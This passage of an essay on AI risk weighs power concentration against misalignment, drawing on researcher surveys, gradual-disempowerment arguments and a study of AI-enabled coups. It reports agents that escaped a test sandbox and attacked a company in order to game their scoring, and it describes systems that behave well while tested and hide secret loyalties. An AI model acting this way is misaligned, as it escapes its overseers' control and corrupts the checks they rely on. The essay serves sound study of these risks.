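Other people might be more optimistic about life under such a regime. AI could make everyone rich if the rulers allowed it, and rulers who could never lose power would have less reason to torture dissidents. Hadshar does not find this very convincing, because some rulers are cruel out of spite or fanaticism. A reader of her forum post argued that people run out of selfish uses for wealth long before they own a galaxy, so even slightly altruistic rulers would give a lot away. That might be true of most people, but people who seize power may not be typical.

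Power might also stay spread out without any special effort. Self-improving AI might progress less than expected, and most powerful people would have strong reasons to stop a rival from overtaking them. Or the forces behind power concentration might be too strong for anyone to stop. Hadshar accepts that either could be true, but thinks too few people have tried to prevent power concentration for anyone to know.

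Her most practical concern is that attempts to help could backfire. Detailed descriptions of how to seize power might inspire someone to try, and people who thought their rivals were about to seize power might try to do it first. Stricter government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for an executive to take over but easier for an official.

For this reason Hadshar advises most people to keep the danger in mind but not work on it directly yet. She makes an exception for those well placed to help, for example by training AI systems to obey the law or checking them for secret loyalties. This advice can still be consistent with the second-highest ranking if newcomers might do harm. In the worked example, the next person does five times as much good on power as on misalignment. That advantage would disappear if they had a 40% chance of doing as much harm on power as they would otherwise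 do good, and no such chance on misalignment.

Some remedies also address both risks, which makes the two groups of workers harder to separate. An auditor checking an AI system for secret loyalty to an executive could also discover that it has hidden goals of its own. If a fifth of the work by the 1,000 people on misalignment helped just as much against power concentration, it would equal the work of 200 extra specialists, enough to remove the five-fold advantage.

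A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving commented on Hadshar's post that power concentration seemed at least as great a risk as AI takeover. The grantmaker wrote that effective altruists and AI safety researchers had historically focused more on misalignment, "but I'm not sure if that choice has held up". The grantmaker hoped that ten times as many people would be doing useful work on power concentration by 2027 and invited them to apply for funding, but warned that the first 50 would find it difficult because the field was "virgin territory". The organisation had reached a similar view ten years earlier.

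## What Hinton, Bengio and surveyed AI researchers fear

Most of the people discussed so far belonged to the founding circle or learned about AI risk from it. If misalignment is simply the worst danger, experts with other careers and other politics should reach the same conclusion. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the best-known people to check. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, one of the highest honours in computer science, with Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, the approach Yudkowsky had rejected. Thousands of less famous AI researchers have also answered surveys about what worries them.

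### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. His politics are far from those of the Extropians. He moved from the United States to Canada in 1987, partly because he disliked the Reagan administration and the military funding of American AI research. In 2024 he told the BBC that the wealth from AI would go to the rich and not to people who lost their jobs. He also said he had recommended a universal basic income to officials in Downing Street.

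At the Nobel banquet that December, Hinton spoke about both people using AI to control others and people losing control of AI. He said authoritarian governments were already using AI for mass surveillance, and he called for urgent action on this and other short-term risks. He described machines more intelligent than people as a longer-term threat to human existence. He also said that companies chasing short-term profits would not make safety their top priority.

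By September 2026 he thought the threat was closer. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that he told the BBC a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, "doesn't seem unreasonable". He thinks an AI system could cause chaos just by talking to people, and could also design computer and biological viruses.

Bengio discussed concentrated power before he became known for warning about extinction. In his June 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that he had been interested in catastrophic risks for about a decade and had previously spoken about discrimination and the concentration of expertise, power and capital in the hands of a small, unrepresentative group. That spring, after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, he had signed an open letter calling for a temporary halt to developing more powerful systems. He and Hinton then signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement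 on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that puts extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war and does not mention concentrated power. LeCun, who worked for Meta, publicly disagreed.

Bengio's essay *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), in the Journal of Democracy, gave power much more space. He wrote that a few people who controlled superhuman AI would have more power than anyone in history, which would be a major threat to democracy. But his main subject was "rogue AIs", which he defined as powerful systems that carry out harmful goals, whether or not anyone intends the harm. This definition covers both a system that obeys a terrorist and one that has escaped human control, so Bengio did not have to choose between them.

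Bengio also argued that concentrated power makes loss of control more likely. Nobody checks dictators, so they act too confidently on a single interpretation of events, and they care more about keeping power than about risks to the population. He therefore expected them to make unsafe decisions about AI. He compared dictators to machine-learning systems that settle on one explanation of the data, and democracies to systems that weigh every plausible explanation. Real democracies often fail to do this, especially in wartime. If he is right, preventing tyranny would also reduce the risk of misalignment, a benefit that the usual severity argument leaves out.

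Bengio proposed a network of independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies, mostly publicly funded, that would develop defensive AI in secret. He thought companies would be tempted to trade safety for market share, and that a single government might use the results against its rivals or domestic opponents. If one laboratory lost control of an AI, or one of the countries became a dictatorship, the others would have comparable systems. He warned that without such a network, licensing rules and limits on open-source AI could leave a few laboratories with too much power.

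Bengio's plan resembles OpenAI's original hope that many AI systems would keep each other in check, but it relies on secrecy instead of openness. It faces Bostrom's objection that systems built from shared methods may share a fault. Bengio also wanted an umbrella organisation to coordinate the laboratories, and someone would have to restrain that organisation too.

His views since then are harder to separate from those of the groups he works with. He chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent his opinions. In September 2026 he was one of the experts behind an AI strategy for Europe. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control of the most advanced AI, lists resilience to AI crises as one of the strategy's five urgent objectives.

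Hinton and Bengio do not share the founders' politics, yet both have made loss of control central to their public warnings. This supports the severity explanation, and libertarianism does not easily explain it. Their politics show more in the remedies they propose. Hinton wants governments to redistribute income, and Bengio wants public, non-profit laboratories. James Hughes had described a similar pattern among transhumanists, whose left and right disagreed more about remedies than about dangers.

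### What published researchers rank highest

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of people who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. AI Impacts did not publish the results of the December 2024 survey until September 2026. About 10% of the 19,874 people invited to that survey replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results.

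In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and her colleagues report on the 2023 edition, which asked 1,345 of its respondents how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The table gives the percentage who answered "substantial" or "extreme".

| Scenario | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI spreads false information | 86 | 83 |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 79 | 77 |
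| Dangerous groups use AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73 | 69–72 |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73 | 69–72 |
| AI makes economic inequality worse | 71 | 69–72 |
| A powerful AI has badly set goals | Between 30 and 71 | 46 |

In 2024, researchers were much more likely to worry about authoritarian control than about misaligned goals. The gap of at least 23 percentage points is too large to be chance, even if only a few hundred people answered. Yet AI safety has more staff working on misalignment than on authoritarian control. The safety and governance researchers who answered the 2020 survey also gave misalignment more weight, although that survey asked what would have caused a catastrophe rather than what deserved concern.

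Grace and her colleagues point out that a scenario might worry people because it is likely, disastrous, or both, so the result counts less against the severity explanation than it seems to. Suppose a researcher sees a 90% chance that some dictator will use AI to control a population, which she considers one-fiftieth as bad as human extinction, and a 10% chance that misaligned AI kills everyone. The expected loss is 0.018 of an extinction from the dictator and 0.1 from misaligned AI, more than five times as much. Yet she might well choose "extreme" for the dictator scenario, because it is so likely, and something milder for misaligned AI.

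Their answers about extinction are hard to reconcile with such a mild rating, though. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power by humanity, the median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. A 10% chance of either surely deserves substantial concern, and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, but only 46% were that concerned about an AI with badly set goals. Some respondents may have expected extinction to come from people misusing AI. Others may not have considered whether their answers were consistent. The median forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but the median for the automation of every occupation was 2098.

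Authoritarian control is also a broader category than power concentration. Governments already use AI for surveillance, so a researcher could rate the scenario as a serious concern without imagining a small group that uses superhuman AI to rule forever.

Other surveys also rank misalignment lower than AI safety does, but they have problems too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They expected the most severe harms of the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, and false information. This survey measured severity more directly, and two of the five risks are forms of power concentration and structural risk. "Dangerous capabilities" does include some of what a misaligned system would need, such as deception and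 self-replication. But five years is a short time, and the threshold for catastrophe was a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named out-of-control AI that threatens human existence as their greatest worry. More named malicious use (11%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). The open-ended question covered only each person's main worry, so the 3% leaves out anyone who put extinction second.

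### How independent are these witnesses?

Bengio had been in contact with AI safety for years. He helped with the Asilomar AI Principles in 2017, the year Open Philanthropy reported a large grant to his group in Montreal. His 2023 essay cites Stuart Russell's book and makes the same argument about self-preservation as Steve Omohundro. In his 2023 statement to the US Senate, *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, he thanked 13 people for their feedback, including the AI safety researchers Michael Cohen and Sören Mindermann.

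Hinton and Bengio are not fully independent of each other either. The journalist Lovely notes that their names come first on an October 2023 position paper that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control".

Their agreement with Bostrom is therefore weak evidence about whether people would discover the danger of misalignment on their own. It is better evidence that the argument holds up when experts examine it. Bengio had a reason to find fault with the argument. He wrote that he would really like to be convinced that there was no need to worry, and that it was psychologically hard to accept that his own research might do severe harm. But LeCun, who has equal expertise, rejected the conclusion.

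The early surveys exposed researchers to the founders' ideas more directly. Before *Superintelligence* came out, Bostrom and Müller wrote to the 100 most cited people in AI, telling them that Bostrom would use the results in the book and giving its subtitle, *Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (letter reproduced in Bostrom and Müller, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2025). AI Impacts quoted part of one of Russell's arguments in its 2016 questionnaire and asked whether it pointed to an important problem (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017).

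AI Impacts has since done more to answer this criticism. In its *FAQ*, Grace explains that the 2023 invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought little or hardly at all about the subject gave a median 5% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, the same as everyone else, so a disproportionate number of replies from AI safety enthusiasts can't explain that figure.

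But the respondents least influenced by AI safety had also thought least about the question. Their 5% might be a considered estimate or just a small number that sounded cautious. For the same reason, their greater concern about authoritarian rulers may reflect what they had read in the news. The most useful opinions would come from people who had studied both dangers closely without first learning about them from AI safety, but very few such people exist.

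### What the incidents of 2026 added

These surveys were answered before July 2026, when OpenAI agents got out of their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The outside organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to a Czech summary of their findings, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could outwit it. The OpenAI researchers running the test did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, and other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

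The attack resembles the break-ins Omohundro predicted for his chess robot. It shows that AI systems can pursue their goals by means their makers did not have in mind, and that people will build systems able to act on real computers, so critics can no longer deny either point.

However, the agents were trying to do well on a test, and their task already involved hacking. A catastrophe of the kind Bostrom described would require systems that seek lasting power and keep it against determined opposition, and the incidents are much weaker evidence about that than about the first steps of his argument.

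How much these incidents should change anyone's mind depends on how unlikely they would be if misalignment were manageable. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that misalignment will prove catastrophic. If such incidents are twice as likely in that case as otherwise, the estimate should rise to about 18%. If careless testing would have produced them either way, the estimate should barely change.

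Some experts became more worried. Paul Christiano, who had long expected a gradual takeoff, sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Opinion among researchers may have shifted too. In December 2024, 34% of AI Impacts' respondents wanted slower AI development over the next five years, and another 34% wanted it faster. In a newer survey, more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). But the two surveys may have reached different people, and respondents might want a slowdown because of either misalignment or power concentration.

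The incidents also raise concerns about power. David Krueger, who wrote the 2020 report on delegation with Andrew Critch, told the Los Angeles Times (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026) that people give AI more and more power as it automates the economy and society. If a company can fail to notice hundreds of its agents attacking another firm, its staff might also fail to notice that an executive had ordered such an attack.

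## The growth of work on coups, competition and gradual disempowerment

An executive who orders AI agents to attack a rival doesn't need employees willing to break the law. In 2025 two groups of researchers wrote at length about what could happen when AI replaces people in this way. One studied how a few people could overthrow a government by using AI in place of soldiers and officials. The other studied how people in general could lose influence without a coup. Both built on efforts since 2018 to widen the field.

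### A political scientist's agenda

Allan Dafoe, who later wrote about structural risk with Remco Zwetsloot, came to AI from political science. CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution*, a notice for a talk at Stanford, describes him as an assistant professor at Yale and a research associate at Bostrom's institute. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, set out a research agenda for the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use advanced AI. He named four ways in which it could cause a catastrophe:

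- Leaders use lie detection, autonomous weapons and constant surveillance to establish a totalitarian government that is very hard to remove.
- Great powers go to war, because one sees an advantage in striking first or because a crisis escalates faster than people can manage.
- Developers build superhuman systems that don't fully share human values.
- Competition repeatedly forces people to give up what they value in order to keep up.

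Misalignment comes third in Dafoe's list, but the order may not be a ranking, because he warned readers not to expect strong advice about priorities. The more important difference from Bostrom's 2002 list is that Dafoe turned tyranny into a set of research questions. He listed six things that help determine whether a government is liberal and democratic: who controls wealth, and the technologies available for surveillance, repression, persuasion, personal advice and collective action. Dictators have needed the consent of officers and soldiers to repress a population, and autonomous weapons could remove that need. Other technologies could help citizens. AI advisers might strengthen them against the state, and cryptography might let the police search data for evidence of a crime without reading all of it.

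Dafoe also argued that the need for new institutions depends on how hard alignment is. If making a system safe adds 1% to 10% to its development cost, the world may manage without radical new institutions. If it more than doubles the cost, competing developers will be tempted to skip the work, and preventing this could take extreme measures. He thought the right institutions might be nearly enough to deal with all four dangers, and that without them perhaps only "a technical miracle" would be enough. People who put alignment first usually argue instead that good institutions are useless if nobody can control the machine.

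Allan Dafoe's new Centre for the Governance of AI, part of the Future of Humanity Institute, was small. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he said that almost a dozen people worked there. The *GovAI Annual Report 2018* lists Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute among the centre's funders.

The essay on structural risk followed in February 2019. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse directs attention to the last step before the harm, when an engineer makes a mistake or a criminal uses the technology. They compared this to asking what set off an avalanche when it would be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep. One of their examples is the European railways of 1914, which worked as intended and were not misused. On a well-known but disputed account, interlocking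 timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a world war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to join the discussion because they study how unintended bad outcomes arise, but complained that most social scientists had been slow to take an interest in AI.

### Losing control without a takeover

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, reached some similar conclusions. In his March 2019 post *What failure looks like*, he wrote that a catastrophe would probably not resemble the stereotype of one malicious system that surprises its creators and overpowers everyone, and he described two other ways to fail.

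In the first scenario, disaster comes slowly as AI systems optimize for whatever people can measure, such as reported crime. In the second, training may select for systems that seek influence without anyone noticing, because such systems have good reason to perform well while people are testing them. They behave usefully for years. Then a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack disrupts normal life, some of them stop cooperating, and others follow because they have less to gain from a failing society. People can't switch them off because too much depends on them.

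In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Christiano explained why people could not reverse this after a certain point. He imagined 100 billion AI employees doing most of the world's work. Together they would be much more powerful than humanity, and they would not want to give the work back.

Both of Christiano's scenarios still involve misaligned systems. Andrew Critch tried to describe a disaster that doesn't depend on any particular system's being at fault. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a post from March 2021, he told several stories in which humanity dies out and no single person or machine is the cause. The best known is the production web:

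- Companies automate their management because automated companies make decisions faster.
- These companies prefer to trade with each other, since a deal with a slower, human-run company holds them up.
- Eventually mines, power stations, factories and transport companies can supply everything the others need, and the web no longer depends on human workers or customers.
- The companies then have no commercial reason to protect people. They gradually use up or pollute things that people need and machines don't, such as clean water.

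Critch called this kind of process agent-agnostic because it doesn't much matter which agent carries out which part. If one company refuses to automate, a competitor takes its business. He considered wars and economies the obvious examples, according to *AI alignment reading group*, an Oregon State University meeting notice that quotes his definition. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert), who helped Critch develop the idea, advised looking at the whole market, including its monopolies, regulators and unions, before any one firm. This is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural risk, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, explicitly connects the two.

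Critch had become very pessimistic by 2024. His personal estimate was a 50% chance, on top of the other risks, that humanity will gradually hand the Earth over to AI and die out as a result. He thought most of that probability fell between 2030 and 2040, though few people who worry about the same process are so confident about the dates.

### Why institutions need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues start by claiming that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing about these systems guarantees it. They argue that the need for human work may do more to keep the systems responsive to people than voting or consumer choice. People easily overlook this because no society has ever managed without human work.

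In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending in the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Shops sell coffee because people want it and can buy it with their wages. If AI does the work, that income goes elsewhere unless governments redistribute it on a scale never seen before. Without that redistribution, companies have less reason to make what people want.

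States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Countries that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Even a totalitarian government needs human police, who might refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt. AI could generate the revenue, do the work of officials and police, and predict protests.

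The paper's account of culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can create ideas and pass them on, an idea could spread even if it is disastrous for people. An early and mostly harmless example is Sydney, the sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

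Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may live very well but decide less and less. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain land, energy or food because AI companies can outbid them.

Suppose that companies run by people start with 90% of the economy and grow by 10% a year, while fully automated companies start with the other 10% and grow by 15% a year. After 50 years, the human-run companies would be 117 times their original size but would have less than half of the economy, and after 100 years they would have less than 10%. Their owners might be extremely rich throughout and notice only late that others now made the important decisions.

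Kulveit and colleagues argue that government intervention, such as taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, would shift the problem to the state. Citizens who live on state payments depend heavily on the state but have no economic leverage over it. State control over AI-made culture has the same drawback, since citizens would then depend on the state for their view of the world as well as their income.

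Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much people still decide, limiting what AI may own or do, strengthening democratic institutions, and doing basic research on how to align a whole society. Their specific ideas include AI delegates that argue on each person's behalf and a tax on AI revenue. But rules that keep people involved usually cost money, so companies have a reason to evade them, and countries that adopt them may fall behind countries that don't. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

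### Would aligned AI prevent it?

Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough. Christiano raised the main objection to this in 2021, when discussing Critch's production web. He argued that a company whose AI really serves its shareholders can also automate everything, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as they do. He asked at what point it would start to use its resources against those shareholders' interests. Some readers concluded that Critch's story was about misaligned systems after all.

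In the growth calculation, the human-run companies fall behind because keeping people in charge slows them down. Christiano's reply implies that aligned AI would remove this handicap, because the owners could let their systems compete at full speed now and spend the profits on themselves later. That works only if the owners can trust systems they no longer understand and still have their wealth when they want to spend it. Wealth has not always protected people during economic upheaval. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who owned most of the important assets at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

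The objection is also much stronger for people who own something. An honest AI adviser could tell an unemployed man how he was losing his influence, but he still couldn't threaten to strike or withhold taxes. The AI used by the state and the companies might be just as well aligned, but with their interests rather than his. In that case most people lose power and the owners keep it, which is closer to power concentration than to the disempowerment of humanity. For the owners to lose power too, it seems that either the AI must be at least partly misaligned or competition must be so fierce that owners can't ask for anything without losing to competitors. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that alignment wouldn't protect most people, but a weaker case that it wouldn't protect anybody.

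Another objection is that gradual change gives people time to react, so the argument holds only if they fail to use it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption is open to doubt, because mass unemployment could bring down governments or lead voters to elect people who close the data centres. Both are more likely while elections and armies still depend on people. Kulveit and colleagues try to explain why people might fail to react, mostly through competition between companies and between states, but they don't show that competitive pressure would be strong enough everywhere.

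The idea has still spread quickly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes gradual loss of control among the catastrophes it classifies, as an unintended result of many systems acting together. In its version, people lose their jobs and end up unable to afford to survive. In the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's scenario, which the 2026 critique also examines, smaller harms weaken society over time until a further shock makes it collapse.

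### How a small group could stage a coup

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups* in April 2025. It takes the main argument of Hadshar's 80,000 Hours profile, that leaders have always needed other people's cooperation, and applies it to coups. In Moscow in August 1991, the men who tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev formally controlled the army and the security service, but the units they relied on would not storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI systems that can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers would remove this obstacle, even in established democracies. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three ways this could happen.

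A head of state or military commander could openly replace people with AI systems loyal only to him. Each replacement might look like a sensible way to save money or lives. Once these systems make up enough of the army and civil service, he could cancel an election without anyone's support.

The head of an AI company could instead make its AI systems secretly loyal to him. Military robots might pass every security test, serve normally for years and then seize the capital on his orders. As AI takes over more AI research, a secretly loyal system could also build the same loyalty into the systems it helps develop, so a few people could corrupt a whole generation of models without the help of the company's engineers.

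A few insiders could also have exclusive access to AI with unmatched abilities, including hacking, weapons design, persuasion and planning. This would be like having a huge staff of brilliant strategists who worked only for them. The danger is greatest if one project gets well ahead of the others. AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) introduces Davidson as a researcher on takeoff speeds who turned to coups more recently. His earlier work is relevant because takeoff speed affects how far ahead one project could get.

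| Route to a coup | Main safeguards proposed | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to a leader | Principles for how governments use AI; systems that refuse to help with a coup | The leader may be able to change the rules or retrain the system |
| Secret loyalty | Audits of AI systems; buying critical systems from several independent developers | Auditors may miss a loyalty that shows itself only on a rare signal |
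| Exclusive access | Sharing the best systems with several institutions; closer government oversight of AI projects | Wider access makes other kinds of misuse easier, and oversight gives officials more power |

The safeguards are much more specific than anything in Bostrom's early papers. For example, an army that buys its drones from three companies is harder to subvert than one that buys from a single company, because a plotter at one company would face drones from the other two. Someone has to adopt these measures before a crisis, and the people best placed to do so include the executives and officials the measures would restrain.

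At least one AI company has adopted such a rule. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, under which they must refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Its reasoning is similar to the coup study's. The rule is a change from treating obedience to the developer as the whole aim. But it protects the public only if training makes the models follow it and nobody inside the company can use a version of the models without it. Outsiders can't easily check either condition.

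Readers also disputed how a human coup would affect the risk from misaligned AI. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that anyone who attempts such a coup has to trust AI systems to seize power and can't use many people to monitor them, which makes it easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves.

Suppose that without any human coups, the chance of an AI takeover would be 20%, leaving an 80% chance of no takeover. If human coups then succeed in 10% of cases, at random, 72% of cases have no takeover of either kind, and preventing the coups would restore eight percentage points. If coup attempts also raise the chance of an AI takeover to 23%, only 67% of cases have no takeover, and preventing the attempts would restore 13 points. On these invented figures, work against coups is worth over one and a half times as much as it first appears. The commenter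 also conceded that if AIs seized a country and then handed it to the person who had told them to seize it, that would be a sign that alignment was working.

### New people, new assumptions or new events

| Work | Earlier affiliation | Discipline | What had recently changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafoe, 2018 | Yale | Political science | Funding: grants for research on AI governance |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019 | Yale | Political science | Politics: nearly 20 countries had announced AI plans |
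| Christiano, *What failure looks like*, 2019 | OpenAI and the online AI safety forums | Theoretical computer science | Takeoff: he had argued for a slow one in 2018 |
| Critch, 2021 | MIRI | Mathematics | Theory: his 2020 report with David Krueger dropped the single agent |
| Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 | Future of Humanity Institute (Kulveit); several universities | Mixed, including machine learning | Language models: chatbots had come into wide use |
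| Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025 | Open Philanthropy (Davidson and Finnveden) | Forecasting and strategy | Language models, and estimates of how fast AI could automate research |

The arrival of new people best explains the first two works. Dafoe had studied the causes of war and the role of technology in history, and he and Zwetsloot asked about institutions, as political scientists tend to do. But they were hardly outsiders by the time they wrote. Dafoe worked at Bostrom's institute with funding that came partly from Open Philanthropy, and in his agenda he thanks Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares for their help.

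The other authors mostly came from within the field. Critch had been a research fellow at MIRI and co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which grew out of the same community. Krueger worked on both the 2020 report and *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Kulveit and colleagues thank Carl Shulman, formerly of the Singularity Institute. Dafoe singled out Hadshar among the contributors to his agenda seven years before she wrote about coups. The founders' politics therefore can't have prevented people in these circles from seeing dangers other than misalignment, though it might have delayed them.

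Revised assumptions better explain the positions of Christiano and Critch. Christiano stopped expecting a sudden jump, and Critch stopped assuming that only one agent would matter. By 2020 Dafoe was himself linking assumptions about AI to research priorities. He contrasted the picture of a single superintelligence with two others, an ecology of AI systems and a general-purpose technology such as electricity. He argued that giving more weight to the superintelligence picture strengthened the case for concentrating on the leading developers and technical safety, while giving more weight to the other two increased the need to study society.

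The two 2025 works complicate the explanation that researchers began to take human power seriously because they stopped expecting one project to take a sudden lead. The works rest on nearly opposite assumptions. *Gradual Disempowerment* does not depend on a jump in capabilities or on any project leading. Davidson's coup study is most worrying if one project gets far ahead in a short time, as Yudkowsky expected in 2008. If the explanation were right, Davidson would be an unlikely person to have taken human power seriously. His work suggests that people who still thought a fast takeoff possible could have studied coups all along.

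Events seem to have influenced this work more in 2025 than in 2018. Chatbots gave people examples of AI companions, AI advisers and automated office work, and Kulveit and colleagues use several of these. Their economic argument owes less to chatbots, since it draws partly on work the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz published in 2018. American politics is a less likely cause of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, because it appeared in January 2025, within days of Donald Trump's return to office, and they must have written most of it earlier. Funding doesn't explain the later works well either. Open Philanthropy had wanted research on political misuse since 2015, so money was available some time before most of this work appeared.

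Another possibility is that few people changed their minds. A commenter on Adamczewski's essay about the shift in arguments suggested that plenty of people in 2010 must already have thought the main danger was bad people using AI. They may not have changed their views or become more vocal, but only come to be counted as part of the field. The commenter also doubted that the old worries all depended on a sudden jump and the new ones didn't, since arms races, a newer concern, are most frightening if someone expects a sudden lead.

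The boundary explanation fits Dafoe well. In 2015, three years before his agenda, he published an article on how economic and military competition limits what societies can do with technology. That argument is the basis of his fourth danger, so AI safety could gain it by hiring him. The explanation also fits Korinek and Stiglitz, whose argument about wages AI safety researchers later adopted. It fits Christiano badly, because he was in the field throughout and changed what he emphasised. The 2020 survey also counts against it, because most respondents had come to think the single-system scenario less likely after entering the field, whereas people who had always held the newer views would have had less to revise.

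If the field did broaden, it opened more to some people than to others. Dafoe said he wrote about extreme risks because his intended readers, including many effective altruists, cared most about extreme stakes. AI ethics researchers who had written about corporate power for years mostly stayed outside the field. Political scientists could join if they shared its interest in catastrophe and found a place at an institute its funders supported. The founding circle had less control than before over which dangers people could discuss, but its institutions and funders still influenced who was paid to discuss them.
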